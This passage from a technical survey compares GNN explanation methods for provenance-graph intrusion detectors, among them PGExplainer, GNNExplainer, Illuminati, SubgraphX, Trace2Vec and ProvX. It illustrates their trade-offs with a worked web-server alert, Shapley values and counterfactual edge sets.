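The randomness comes from ε, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so e changes smoothly with ω. Lowering the temperature τ pushes e towards 0 or 1, and as τ approaches 0, e becomes 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. For example, an edge with ω = 2 has θ = 0.88, and a draw of ε = 0.3 gives it a weight of 0.99999 at τ = 0.1, 0.64 at τ = 2 and 0.56 at τ = 5.

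For every training alert, PGExplainer computes ω for all edges, draws one or more masks, runs the detector on the masked graphs and compares the outputs with the original. It adds up the losses over all the alerts and adjusts the small network to reduce the total. PGExplainer's loss is lowest when the masked graph reproduces the original probability, whereas GNNExplainer's loss falls whenever the probability of the chosen label rises, so it rewards removing benign events that count against the alarm.

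Once PGExplainer is trained, explaining a new alert takes only one pass through the detector to get the node vectors and one pass through the small network for each edge. The user then keeps the K highest-scoring edges. Luo and colleagues also propose a penalty for use with a fixed budget B. The penalty is zero when the edge weights sum to at most B and grows with any excess. They left it out of their main comparison to keep it fair to GNNExplainer.

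### Fitting one alert or learning from many

PGExplainer's main advantage is speed. The time it takes to explain a new alert is proportional to the number of edges, whereas GNNExplainer's time is proportional to the number of edges times the number of optimization rounds. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times, not counting the time to train PGExplainer.

When there are few alerts, training PGExplainer can take up most of the time it saves over GNNExplainer. A study by He and colleagues timed both methods on five sets of small graphs from source code and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). On graphs of double-free errors, where a program releases the same memory twice, GNNExplainer took 93 seconds, while PGExplainer took 2.4 seconds plus 83.5 seconds of training. PGExplainer was slower on the other four sets when training was included, but explaining twice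 as many graphs would have been enough to make up the training time on any of them.

GNNExplainer may be fast enough in any case. Most US organisations receive 17,000 alerts a week, according to an industry estimate cited by He and colleagues. At the 4 to 9 seconds per graph that Ganz and colleagues measured on source code, one machine would take 19 to 43 hours to explain a week's alerts. Larger provenance graphs would take longer.

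PGExplainer is also more consistent in that, once trained, it always gives the same alert the same mask. If it has learned to score reads of account files above outside connections, it will resolve the tie between e2 and e3 the same way every time. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, also credit it with better scalability and stability than GNNExplainer. Retraining it from another random start can still change its explanations, and measurements of stability depend on how it is defined. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reports two stability scores. At every budget, one is lower for GNNExplainer and the other is lower for PGExplainer.

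PGExplainer's consistency comes with a bias towards whatever the training alerts have in common. The original tests of both methods do little to reveal this bias. Ying and colleagues attached 80 identical house-shaped patterns to a random graph and trained a GNN to recognise each node's position in a house. On this and three similar tasks, GNNExplainer identified the planted edges more accurately than gradients or attention weights, by 17.1% on average. Luo and colleagues reused these tasks and added one that classifies whole graphs, each containing either a house or a ring of five nodes. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge. PGExplainer's AUC was up to 24.7% higher than the best earlier method's. However, these tests repeat the same patterns across examples, which favours an explainer that learns shared patterns,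 and real intrusions vary much more.

The bias could hide the unusual part of an attack. For example, if nearly all the training alerts involve a web server launching a shell, PGExplainer may rank an ordinary shell launch above the unfamiliar edges created when an attacker plants a malicious scheduled task. GNNExplainer does not carry over this bias because it learns a new mask for each alert. PGExplainer must also be retrained whenever the detector is, because retraining the detector changes the meaning of its node vectors.

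Another weakness is that the node vectors also contain information about neighbouring nodes, as they do for Grad-CAM. If bash also loads a harmless system library, the edge to that library has bash's suspicious-looking vector at one end and a library vector influenced by bash at the other. The small network may have trouble distinguishing this edge from an attack edge.

Benign-looking explanations are hard to judge, as a disagreement over molecules shows. The GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers both explain a GNN that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and nitrogen groups, and Ying and colleagues counted the rings as correct. Luo and colleagues counted them as a mistake because carbon rings are also common in harmless molecules. PGExplainer marked only the nitrogen groups. Neither judgement shows whether the GNN relied on the rings. An analyst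 faces the same uncertainty when an explanation includes a log entry like e4.

### Edges at half strength

A mask gives the detector edges with fractional weights, such as 0.4 or 0.7, that do not appear in its training data. Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem because the weights themselves may affect the prediction.

The three-line network from the discussion of DeepLIFT matches the web-server formula on whole edges but can differ from it on fractional ones. If e1 and e4 have weight 1, e2 and e3 have weight 0.5 and e5 has weight 0, the formula gives a score of 2, but the network gives 3 because it treats two half-events as one whole event. Two detectors that agree on every possible real graph can therefore produce different masks.

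With this mask, the network reproduces the full graph's score, and the prediction loss is only 0.049. But if each edge is instead kept independently with probability equal to its weight, a quarter of the resulting graphs contain neither e2 nor e3 and raise no alarm. The average loss over all the sampled graphs is 0.365. The two losses differ because GNNExplainer takes a shortcut and computes the loss on one averaged graph. Ying and colleagues justify this with Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex loss, but acknowledge that neural networks don't meet this condition. Even for a convex loss, the inequality guarantees only that the averaged graph's loss is no higher than the average loss, so a low loss on the averaged graph doesn't guarantee a low loss on real subgraphs. The support for the shortcut is empirical, as Ying and colleagues found that it often led to good explanations.

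The entropy penalty reduces the problem, but *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) notes that it cannot guarantee weights of exactly 0 or 1. Researchers disagree about whether PGExplainer does better. Yuan and colleagues describe its masks as approximately discrete, and *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) credits them with easing the introduced-evidence problem, but the 2022 survey classifies them as soft. PGExplainer's original settings support the survey's classification. Luo and colleagues lower the temperature τ from 5 during training but stop at 2, because lower values can make the network harder to train. At τ = 2, an edge with a keep-probability of 0.88 still gets a weight anywhere between 0.38 and 0.92 in 90% of draws.

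Users can catch the worst failures by running the detector once more on only the final K edges, all at full weight, to see whether they still set off the alarm.

That check can also fail when the detector pools over nodes, because nodes without edges still enter the average. If a detector reacts strongly to the presence of a node for /etc/passwd, the alarm may persist even with every edge masked. The prediction loss then provides little information about the edges, and their ranking depends mostly on the penalties and the random initialization.

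### Event types, time and missing links

Neither explainer was designed for provenance graphs, where the same two nodes may share many events of different kinds. For example, nginx may read a configuration file and later overwrite it. GNNExplainer can in principle tell these events apart, since Ying and colleagues allow a separate set of weights for each edge type. However, the GNNExplainer class in DGL, another graph-learning library, does not support this because it takes a homogeneous graph, which has only one type of node and one type of edge. Separate weights also don't help if the detector ignores edge types, as a plain GCN does.

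PGExplainer cannot distinguish a read from a write between the same process and file if both edges run from process to file, even when the detector can. Its network receives only the vectors of the two endpoints, so both events get the same score, as do repeated reads at different times. An implementer could add the event type and timestamp to the network's input, but the published method does not include them.

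The order of events can change what an explanation means. If bash contacted the outside address before it read /etc/passwd, that connection cannot have been used to send the file. A detector without timestamps gives both orders the same score, and a mask does not show the analyst which order occurred. *PROVEX* (2025) adapts GNNExplainer to Kairos, a detector that processes timestamps.

The selected edges may also be disconnected. For a node-level alarm, an edge can affect the output only if its messages reach the flagged node, so Ying and colleagues expect the explanation to be a small connected subgraph. This expectation does not hold for graph-level alarms, because pooling collects information from every node directly. An explanation might include an attacker writing a malicious file and a scheduled job contacting an outside address, but omit the job executing the file. An analyst would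 then be unable to see from the explanation how the two events are related.

For whole graphs, Ying and colleagues keep only the largest connected piece of the explanation. That works for a chemical group in a molecule, but in this example it would discard half the attack. Luo and colleagues propose a penalty on pairs of edges that share a node:

H(e, e′) = −[ (1 − e)·log(1 − e′) + e·log e′ ]

The penalty is high when one edge has a large weight and its neighbour a small one, so it favours explanations that include neighbouring edges together. In a test on one artificial graph with added noise, it produced a connected explanation, while the plain method left scattered edges. On a provenance graph, the penalty could bring irrelevant edges into the explanation at hubs. In the web-server alert, e1, e4 and e5 all share nginx, so a high weight on the shell launch would also raise the weights of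 the log entry and the irrelevant page read. A process with 1,000 events has 499,500 pairs of neighbouring edges, and in a typical attack nearly all of them are between benign events.

### Illuminati: adding nodes and attributes

He et al. designed Illuminati for security graphs, arguing that an edge mask alone often picks the wrong nodes. In a source code graph, for example, each node is a statement, and the analyst needs to know which one is at fault. The same argument applies to provenance graphs, where an analyst may want to know which process to shut down.

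GNNExplainer has an optional mask for node features, but all nodes share it, so a feature it marks as important is marked for every process and file in the graph. Illuminati learns a separate weight for each attribute of each node, together with the edge weights, using the same repeated adjustment as GNNExplainer. To limit introduced evidence, it draws weights from the hard concrete distribution, which stretches PGExplainer's random weights beyond the range from 0 to 1, for example to between −0.1 and 1.1, and then clips them to that range. A weight of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is clipped to 1, while a weight of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is clipped to 0. The detector therefore receives many edges either whole or not at all.

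Illuminati then scores each node, starting with the importance of each message, which is the edge's weight multiplied by the combined weight of the sending node's attributes. It summarises the node's outgoing and incoming messages separately and then combines the two results, for instance by taking the maximum at both steps. Illuminati avoids the geometric mean because unimportant edges would hide an important one. If a process has one edge with weight 0.9 and 999 with weight 0.01, the geometric mean is about 0.01, whereas the maximum is 0.9. The maximum suits an attack hidden in a busy process, but it also gives a high score to any hub with a single highly weighted edge.

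The main test measured how often a detector kept its original prediction when it received only the selected nodes and the edges between them. It covered three kinds of memory error in C code and two kinds of flaw in smart contracts:

| Method | Double free | Use after free | Null pointer | Reentrancy | Infinite loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 81.7% | 74.9% | 85.0% | 81.3% | 72.0% |
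| PGExplainer | 90.1% | 77.2% | 92.2% | 84.9% | 73.6% |
| Illuminati | 88.0% | 80.8% | 97.3% | 93.4% | 78.2% |

He and colleagues report an improvement of 10.3 percentage points for Illuminati, from 77.3% to 87.6%. The lower figure matches the average of three competitors, including PGM-Explainer, a weaker method that fits a probabilistic model to the effects of random changes. Against PGExplainer alone, the average gain is about 4 points. The test also gives Illuminati an advantage because it compares choices of nodes, which GNNExplainer and PGExplainer derive from their edge masks.

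The smart-contract detectors classify even an empty graph as vulnerable, and the code detectors classify it as safe. An explanation can therefore keep a prediction that matches this default without containing any relevant evidence. The graphs also averaged only about 4 to 18 nodes, so the results are weak evidence about alerts with thousands of events.

Some of Illuminati's benefits may not carry over to provenance graphs. In the C code, each attribute records whether a statement contains a particular keyword, so a high weight on "free" is easy to interpret. If a detector turns file paths into Word2Vec vectors, a high weight on a vector's seventeenth number means nothing to an analyst. Illuminati can instead use one shared weight for all of a node's attributes, which would at least identify the file or process. He et al. say the method could also handle edge types, but the detectors they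 tested did not use them.

These explainers are also limited by the access they need to the detector. GNNExplainer must be able to compute gradients through the network, but its user need not know how the network works. It is therefore reasonable both for Mukherjee and colleagues to call it white-box and for He and colleagues to say that it, like Illuminati, requires no prior knowledge of the detector. PGExplainer needs the node vectors as well as the gradients.

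One of He and colleagues' own examples shows that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the detector. In code that used memory after freeing it, Illuminati highlighted lines that matched human understanding of the flaw. But when the detector received only the explanation, its probability of a vulnerability fell from 0.980 to 0.014. The three competing methods did slightly worse. The highlighted lines may well have been the right ones for a programmer to fix, but they were not enough to trigger the alarm.

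## SubgraphX: searching for a connected subgraph with Shapley values

Masks give the detector fractional edges, and the edges they select may not be connected. SubgraphX avoids both problems by removing whole nodes from the alert graph, one at a time, and keeping the remaining graph connected. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue that people understand a connected subgraph more easily than a set of separate edges. Their method searches for small subgraphs with high Shapley values, a measure from game theory used here to score how much a subgraph contributes to the detector's output.

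### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. A group of players is called a coalition, and f(S) is the payoff that coalition S would earn without the others. If player i joins S, the payoff changes by f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S), which is the player's marginal contribution to S. This contribution can depend heavily on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the players could arrive:

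φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ], summed over all coalitions S without i

Here n is the number of players and |S| is the size of the coalition. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i.

When SubgraphX explains an alarm, the players are nodes and the payoff is the detector's output on only part of the graph. The formula for the web-server alert is defined on edges, so in this example the players are edges instead.

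Launching the shell (e1) adds 4 to the score if the file read (e2) or the outgoing connection (e3) is already present, and nothing otherwise. At least one of them comes before e1 in two-thirds of the orders, so e1 has a Shapley value of 2.67. The file read adds 4 only if e1 comes before it and e3 after it, which happens in one-sixth of the orders, so e2 gets 0.67. By symmetry, e3 also gets 0.67. The log entry (e4) always adds 1, and the page read (e5) never adds anything.

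The values add up to 5, which is the full alert's score minus the empty graph's score. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of four properties that together uniquely determine the Shapley value. The other three are that interchangeable players get equal values, that a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and that a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each game.

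Despite these guarantees, the ranking is not a good explanation. The credit is split between e2 and e3, as can happen with GNNExplainer's mask, so both rank below the harmless log entry. As a result, the top two edges, e1 and e4, do not trigger an alarm.

### Scoring a whole subgraph

SubgraphX deals with this by treating the entire candidate subgraph as one player and each node outside it as a separate player. The table shows the same idea applied to groups of edges.

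| Edges treated as one player | Shapley value | Score of these edges alone | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 and e4 | 3.67 | −1 | no |
| e1 and e2 | 4 | 2 | yes |
| e1, e2 and e3 (the whole attack) | 4 | 2 | yes |
| e1, e2 and e4 | 5 | 3 | yes |

For two-edge subgraphs, the group score correctly ranks e1 and e2 above e1 and e4. The margin is small because the score for e1 and e4 includes their contribution to coalitions that already contain e2 or e3. A high Shapley value therefore does not guarantee that a subgraph can trigger the alarm by itself.

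With three edges, an exact search selects the set containing the log entry, worth 5, over the true attack, worth 4. SubgraphX uses the predicted probability instead of the score s, but the order is the same (0.833 to 0.723). The outgoing connection adds nothing once the file read is in the set. Even a budget of four edges does not ensure that the search selects the outgoing connection, because adding either it or the irrelevant page read to e1, e2 and e4 gives a set worth 5.

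### The search tree

A graph has far too many connected subgraphs to score them all. SubgraphX explores a selection with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that game-playing programs use to decide which moves deserve more analysis. The root of the tree is the whole alert graph, each move removes a node, and each position is the subgraph that remains. One round works as follows:

1. Start from the whole graph and list the nodes that could go next. Yuan and colleagues consider at most 12, chosen by their number of neighbours.
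2. Remove each candidate in turn, along with its edges. If the graph falls apart, keep only the largest piece.
3. Compute the Shapley value of each resulting subgraph.
4. Choose one removal by the rule below and repeat from its subgraph until the graph is within the size limit.
5. Add the final subgraph's score to the running total of every removal on the path.

After 20 rounds in the original experiments, the method returns the highest-scoring of the final subgraphs. At each step, it chooses the removal a with the highest value of

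Q(a) + λ · R(a) · √(ΣC) / (1 + C(a))

C(a) is the number of times earlier rounds chose this removal, and ΣC is the sum of these counts over all removals available at that point. Q(a) is the average score of the final subgraphs those rounds reached. R(a) is the Shapley value of the subgraph immediately after the removal. The first term favours removals that have worked well, while the second favours promising ones that the search has rarely tried, and λ controls the balance between the two terms.

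Suppose λ is 10 and the search is choosing between two removals. Removal A has R = 0.8 and has been tried once, in a round that ended with a score of 0.8. Removal B has R = 0.6 and is untried. The rule gives A a value of 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 and B a value of 6, so the next round tries B. If that round ends with a score of 0.5, A rises to 6.46 and B falls to 4.74, so the search returns to A.

Yuan and colleagues set λ to 5 or 10, which makes the second term large. With λ at 10, a removal chosen in each of the first 19 rounds would still have a second term of about 2.2 times R. The search therefore depends more on a subgraph's immediate score than on the score at the end of its path. The immediate score is a weak guide to the first removals from a large provenance graph, because removing any one of several hundred benign nodes barely changes it.

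### Sampling coalitions and blanking nodes

An exact Shapley value for a graph with 30 players takes 2³⁰, or about a billion, runs of the detector. One of SubgraphX's two approximations is to draw 100 random coalitions for each candidate, run the detector on each with and without the candidate, and average the differences. To match the weights in the formula, the software can shuffle the players and use those ahead of the candidate as the coalition. Choosing each player by coin flip would give different values, such as 3 instead of 2.67 for e1.

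The second approximation limits the coalitions to nodes within L steps of the candidate, where L is the number of message-passing layers. More distant nodes exchange no messages with the candidate, so Yuan and colleagues assume they interact with it very little. However, the detector's final steps can combine distant parts of a graph. Muschalik and colleagues found that interactions extend beyond the range of message passing when several layers follow the pooling step. Wu and colleagues' detectors have several layers after pooling. The sigmoid can also make distant parts interact. A file theft may raise the probability of attack from 0.1 to 0.9 when the rest of the graph is blank, but add almost nothing if another part of the attack has already raised it to 0.99. SubgraphX always blanks the distant nodes, so it would miss this overlap.

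Blanking a node sets its features to zero but keeps the node and its edges. Yuan and colleagues chose this because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure. Like DeepLIFT's reference input, a blank node may not resemble anything in the training data. Muschalik and colleagues instead replace the node's features with the graph's average, but the average of a process, a file and a socket is not a realistic entity either.

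Blank nodes also still pass messages. If SubgraphX blanks bash, information about /etc/passwd still reaches nginx in the second layer because bash relays it. An alarm that depends on the shape of the graph, such as one process contacting hundreds of addresses, could remain even when every node is blank. SubgraphX would then give the responsible nodes low scores.

Random coalitions also produce combinations that never occur in practice. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a positive film review containing the words "good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". A coalition of "not" and "good" lowers the apparent importance of "good", although nothing in the sentence connects the two words directly. *GStarX* replaces the Shapley value with a value that ignores coalitions in which the player is cut off from the rest. This replacement is less suitable for a graph-level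 intrusion detector, which combines unconnected events when it pools the graph.

### The number of detector runs

Yuan and colleagues timed SubgraphX on 50 molecules averaging 25 atoms. It took 77.8 seconds per molecule, compared with 16.2 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer, which also needed 362 seconds of training. Computing exact Shapley values from every coalition took more than ten hours. A version that sampled coalitions from all nodes, not just nearby ones, took 865 seconds and gave explanations of similar quality. Yuan and colleagues credit their approximations with an elevenfold speed-up, but most of the difference arises because the slower version used 1,000 samples per candidate instead of 100.

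SubgraphX took longer, but the atoms it selected had more effect on the prediction. Blanking them lowered the predicted probability by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. The test somewhat favours SubgraphX because it blanks nodes in the same way SubgraphX does in its own scoring.

Provenance graphs are much larger. The DARPA attack graphs that Mukherjee and colleagues use average 777 nodes, and their case studies allow 40 nodes per explanation. With the original settings, each removal requires up to 12 × 100 × 2 = 2,400 detector runs. Reducing 777 nodes to 40 one at a time takes 737 removals, or up to about 1.8 million runs in the first round. At a millisecond per run, that round would take about half an hour, and 20 rounds with little overlap would take nearly ten hours. GNNExplainer needs a few hundred forward and backward passes. Users can shorten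 SubgraphX's search by removing several nodes at once or drawing fewer coalitions, but either change makes the search less reliable.

Exact methods offer little help on provenance graphs. GraphSHAP-IQ, by Muschalik and colleagues, computes exact Shapley values for one 30-atom molecule in 7,693 model runs instead of a billion. But it requires a detector with a linear final stage, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of nodes that can influence any one node through message passing. A two-layer detector passes messages two steps, and all files attached to a busy web server are within two steps of each other, so this number of nodes can approach the size of the whole graph.

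### Busy nodes

Requiring a connected explanation barely narrows the search around a hub. If a server has touched 1,000 files, the server and any ten of them form a connected subgraph, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten. Limiting coalitions to nearby nodes doesn't help, because almost every node is nearby. Wu and colleagues report that star-shaped structures, such as those around nginx, are common in the DARPA E3 data and that a fixed edge budget cannot cover a hub's many interactions.

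The order in which the search removes nodes also affects its speed and the quality of its explanations. On the molecules, the search took 21.5 seconds when it considered the best-connected nodes first and 107 seconds when it considered the least connected first. Starting with the best-connected nodes is faster because removing a hub can discard a large part of the graph at once. The explanations were slightly worse, though, with an average fall in probability of 0.61 instead of 0.66.

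The loss could be greater on a provenance graph, where the best-connected nodes are often the processes that link the parts of an attack. In the web-server alert, nginx and bash have three edges each, and every other node has one. A search that considered only the two best-connected nodes would have to start by removing nginx or bash. Removing either one also deletes the shell launch, and there is no alarm without it.

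Starting with the least connected nodes avoids this, but a stolen file that only one process has touched has a single edge, and so do hundreds of harmless files. If 1,000 nodes tie for the fewest edges, which 12 the search considers may depend only on their order in the data.

### Results that change between runs

SubgraphX can return different explanations for the same alert. Most of this variation must come from the coalitions it samples to estimate Shapley values, because the published tree search uses no randomness when choosing which node to remove. Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute its uneven results on one DARPA attack to the tree search.

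In the web-server alert, for example, the pair e1 and e2 contributes 4 to every coalition, so sampling always gives its exact value. The pair e1 and e4 contributes 5 in two-thirds of cases and 1 in the rest, for a true average of 3.67. With 100 samples, its estimate exceeds 4 about 3% of the time, and SubgraphX would then rank it above e1 and e2 even though it cannot raise the alarm. A large search makes thousands of such comparisons, many between subgraphs whose values are closer. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate. Running the search several times would show which nodes appear consistently, but it multiplies an already large amount of computation.

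### Connected explanations and separate attack stages

An analyst can read a connected explanation as a sequence of events. If SubgraphX returns nginx, bash, /etc/passwd and the outside address, an analyst can see that the web server launched a shell, which read a file and contacted another machine. *GISExplainer* (2024), which applies Shapley values to edges, also requires connected explanations, on the grounds that disconnected ones are counterintuitive and may be unfaithful.

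A connection in a provenance graph does not always mean that one event led to another. Nearly every program reads the same few system libraries, so a malicious process and an unrelated text editor may be only two steps apart. SubgraphX ignores the direction and time of events when it checks whether a subgraph is connected. An analyst could mistake a shared library for a step in the attack.

Requiring a connected subgraph also makes it harder to explain attacks whose stages are far apart. Suppose two stages involve three nodes each and the shortest path between them passes through six benign nodes. An explanation that includes both stages needs 12 nodes. With a budget of ten, SubgraphX has to leave out part of the attack, and even with 12, half of its explanation is benign. If the search removes a node on the path, keeping only the largest piece can discard a whole stage, as with GNNExplainer.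 In a DARPA phishing attack, SubgraphX found Firefox creating copies of the malware but, as Mukherjee and colleagues note, missed the malware being written to disk and reading sensitive files.

One solution is to allow several connected subgraphs. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents MAGE, which measures how strongly each pair of nodes interacts, then selects several separate groups within a limit on the total number of nodes. It computes the interactions once, whereas SubgraphX has to score every new candidate. MAGE can also show groups that count against the prediction. On molecules, images and text, it improved explanation accuracy by up to 27.55% over the best competitor. For an intrusion, it could return the first break-in and a later theft as two pieces, but the analyst would still have to work out how they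 are related.

### What black-box access requires

SubgraphX needs no gradients or node vectors, but it needs the number of GNN layers to restrict the coalitions. A user without this information can sample from the whole graph, which takes more computation.

The user must also be able to submit altered graphs. A commercial product that accepts only raw logs may offer no way to blank a node. If a product reports only whether there is an alarm, without a probability, then {e1, e2}, {e1, e2, e4} and the whole attack all have a Shapley value of 1, and the search has no basis for choosing among them.

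### Trace2Vec: tree search over past events

*Detecting Complex Multi-Step Attacks with Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes Trace2Vec, an attack-detection system that uses Monte Carlo tree search. Its detector scores single events in a graph that changes over time. Attacks are rare in real logs, so Liu and colleagues created artificial examples from published threat reports, trained the network on them and then refined it with a small number of real attack events.

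To explain a flagged event, Trace2Vec searches for the earlier events that best account for it. A component called the sniffer combines part of the trained detector with a small neural network and rates the relevance of each earlier event. The excavator then runs the tree search. It starts with all candidate events, repeatedly removes those the sniffer rates least relevant, and uses the detector to score the small set that remains. Unlike SubgraphX, Trace2Vec removes events instead of nodes, takes time into account, does not compute Shapley values, and needs access to the detector's internals. The sniffer reduces the computation the search needs, but if it rates an attack event too low, the search may remove that event early.

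Liu and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. CERT contains simulated logs of employees' logins, emails, web visits, file use and external storage devices. The researchers sampled 41 users with 1.3 million events, 470 of which were malicious. ATLAS contains system, network and browser logs from attacks on several computers. On CERT, Trace2Vec's best fidelity score was 1.94, compared with 1.62 for TGNNExplainer, an earlier tree-search method for graphs that change over time, and about 0.7 for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. The study did not include SubgraphX.

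An explanation gets a higher score on this fidelity measure if it pushes the detector's output further towards the correct label than the full graph does. It can therefore raise its score by leaving out benign events that made the detector less certain, so a high score does not mean that it reproduces the original output. When explanations could keep only a tenth of the graph, Trace2Vec scored slightly below all three competitors, although analysts are most likely to read short explanations.

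A case study gives more direct evidence about attack events. In it, an employee logged into a colleague's computer and looked through sensitive files, then returned later to copy some and email them out. Liu and colleagues added ordinary activity so that the record covered five months. When they traced the attack back from one of its last events, TGNNExplainer omitted the whole first visit because it limits the neighbours per node and drops the oldest. Trace2Vec recovered the visit. This is one example, partly constructed by the researchers, but it shows that an explainer can lose the start of a slow attack before its search begins.

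## Two alternatives built for provenance graphs: counterfactual edges and substitute decision trees

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX all look for events that support an alarm. Two systems designed for provenance graphs work differently. ProvX searches for the fewest events whose removal would cancel the alarm. ProvExplainer trains a decision tree to imitate the detector and then explains the tree.

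### Sufficient and necessary edges

Let f(G) be the label the detector gives to the alert graph G, and let S be a set of its edges.

- S is sufficient if f(S) = f(G), meaning that the alarm stays on when only S remains.
- S is necessary if f(G − S) ≠ f(G), meaning that the alarm goes off when S is removed.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), which presents the CF² method, links sufficiency to factual explanations and necessity to counterfactual ones. Both definitions need a limit on the explanation's size, because the whole graph usually passes both tests. Necessity applies to the set S as a whole, so the detector may still raise the alarm when any single edge in S is removed, but not when all of them are.

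The two properties come apart on the web-server alert:

| Edges | Score if only these remain | Score if these are removed | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 (launch of the shell) | −2 | −1 | no | yes |
| e2 (file read) | −2 | 3 | no | no |
| e2 and e3 (file read and outgoing connection) | −2 | −1 | no | yes |
| e1 and e2 | 2 | −1 | yes | yes |
| e1, e2 and e3 (the whole attack) | 2 | −1 | yes | yes |

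A counterfactual method may therefore return only e1, leaving out the file read and the outgoing connection.

The redundant edges e2 and e3 form a second counterfactual. A search for the smallest change would miss this pair because removing e1 alone is a smaller change. Together, the two counterfactuals contain the whole attack and nothing else. They exclude the harmless log entry (e4) because it never affects whether there is an alarm.

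Listing every counterfactual that cannot be made smaller would thus explain this alert perfectly, but their number can grow exponentially on a large graph. A partial remedy that needs less computation is to search again while forbidding the removal of e1, which would lead to e2 and e3.

CF² instead looks for one set of edges that is both sufficient and necessary. According to *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023), it checks the probability of the original label twice, once with only the selected edges and once without them. This rules out e1 alone as a complete answer, but e1 and e2 together pass both tests, so the explanation can still omit the outgoing connection.

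### How ProvX chooses edges

Wu and colleagues first published ProvX in August 2025 and later revised the paper under the title *Cutting the Fuse*. Like GNNExplainer, ProvX learns a separate mask for each alert, with a weight m = sigmoid(M) on every edge. Its objective is nearly the reverse. GNNExplainer tries to keep the alarm with few edges, whereas ProvX tries to cancel the alarm while keeping as many edges as it can:

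L = α · P(attack | masked graph) + (1 − α) · D

The first term is the flip loss, the probability that the detector still assigns to "attack". The second, D, is the distance loss, the binary cross-entropy between the mask and the original graph. For an existing edge with weight m, this equals −log m, which is zero if the edge is untouched and rises without limit as m approaches zero. α balances the two losses.

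ProvX then works as follows:

1. Start from random edge weights.
2. Run the detector on the masked graph, compute L and adjust M to reduce it. Wu and colleagues repeat this for 200 rounds.
3. After 60% of the rounds, record every weight below 0.05 or above 0.95. From then on, add a penalty proportional to the squared distance between each of these weights and its recorded value.
4. Score each edge as 1 − m, so that the edges the mask weakened most come first, and return the top K.

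Wu and colleagues call step 3 staged solidification. If an edge had a weight of 0.03 when ProvX recorded it and later drifts to 0.23, it adds 0.04 to the penalty, which they multiply by 0.5. Without this step, removing the selected edges reversed fewer predictions. Starting it too early also made the results worse, because the search had too little time to explore. The penalty makes confident choices more stable, including wrong ones.

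The best α was 0.6 for GCN, 0.8 for GAT and 0.9 for GraphSAGE. Above these values, the explanations reversed fewer predictions and matched the attack labels less well. A company can tune α on its own alerts by checking how many predictions reverse, but it needs labels to check how well the explanations match real attacks.

### A benign edge in second place

The web-server alert shows a weakness in this loss. With α = 0.8 and D averaged over the five edges, the loss is lowest at these weights:

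| Edge | Mask weight m | ProvX score 1 − m |
|---|---|---|
| e1: nginx executes bash | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| e4: nginx writes its access log | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| e2, e3 and e5 | 1 | 0 |

The masked graph has an attack probability of 0.20. Removing e1 alone cancels the alarm, but ProvX still ranks the log entry second because the flip loss keeps falling with the attack probability after the label has changed. The other two attack edges, the file read and the outgoing connection, tie with the irrelevant page read. Once the mask has weakened e1, these two edges have little effect on the score, so weakening them would only add to the distance loss. The edges rank in the same order with α at 0.6 or 0.9.

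The fixed budget K adds to the problem because ProvX returns K edges whether reversing the decision takes one or fifty. A list of ten may include nine unnecessary edges, or it may be too short, since the mask can slightly weaken hundreds of edges and the list keeps only a few. On average, removing the ten edges reverses the decision in only about half of the test alerts.

In that test, Wu and colleagues also alter the features of the nodes at the ends of the removed edges, and in the first version of the paper they randomise these features. This is sensible because deleting the edge to /etc/passwd would otherwise leave the file's node in the pooled average. But ten edges can have up to 20 end nodes, and one of them may be a web server with hundreds of other connections. The prediction may then reverse because the server's features changed, not because one event was removed.

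### Cancelling the alarm and stopping the attack

A counterfactual can leave out parts of an attack, as a Firefox intrusion from the DARPA THEIA recordings shows. Removing the interactions among four programs used in the attack (`clean`, `profile`, `wdev` and `mail`) reversed the prediction. Removing three other sets of interactions, including those between a malicious address and a command shell, did not. Like e3 in the web-server alert, these interactions were part of the attack but did not decide the detector's prediction. An analyst would still want the address in order to block it.

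Wu and colleagues warn that analysts may overlook threats outside the list, and that reversing a prediction does not show that blocking the event would stop the attack. If the detector in the web-server example instead raised an alarm only above a score of 2.5, removing the log entry would lower the score from 3 to 2 and cancel the alarm. The log entry would be a valid counterfactual of the smallest possible size, but preventing nginx from writing its log would not hinder the attacker.

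Deleting an edge also differs from preventing an event. If nginx had never launched bash, bash could not have read the file or contacted the outside address. ProvX deletes the launch but leaves the later events in place, which produces a history that could not occur on a real machine. An analyst can make up for this by tracing forward from the edge that ProvX returns. Tracing from the launch of bash leads straight to the file read and the connection, but tracing from an edge into a busy server could lead to thousands of harmless events.

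### Run times and access to the detector

Wu and colleagues timed ProvX on ordinary processors without a graphics card:

| Phase | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the detector | 113 s | 174 s | 140 s |
| Learning the masks | 733 s | 1,196 s | 994 s |
| Evaluating the explanations | 3 s | 4 s | 4 s |

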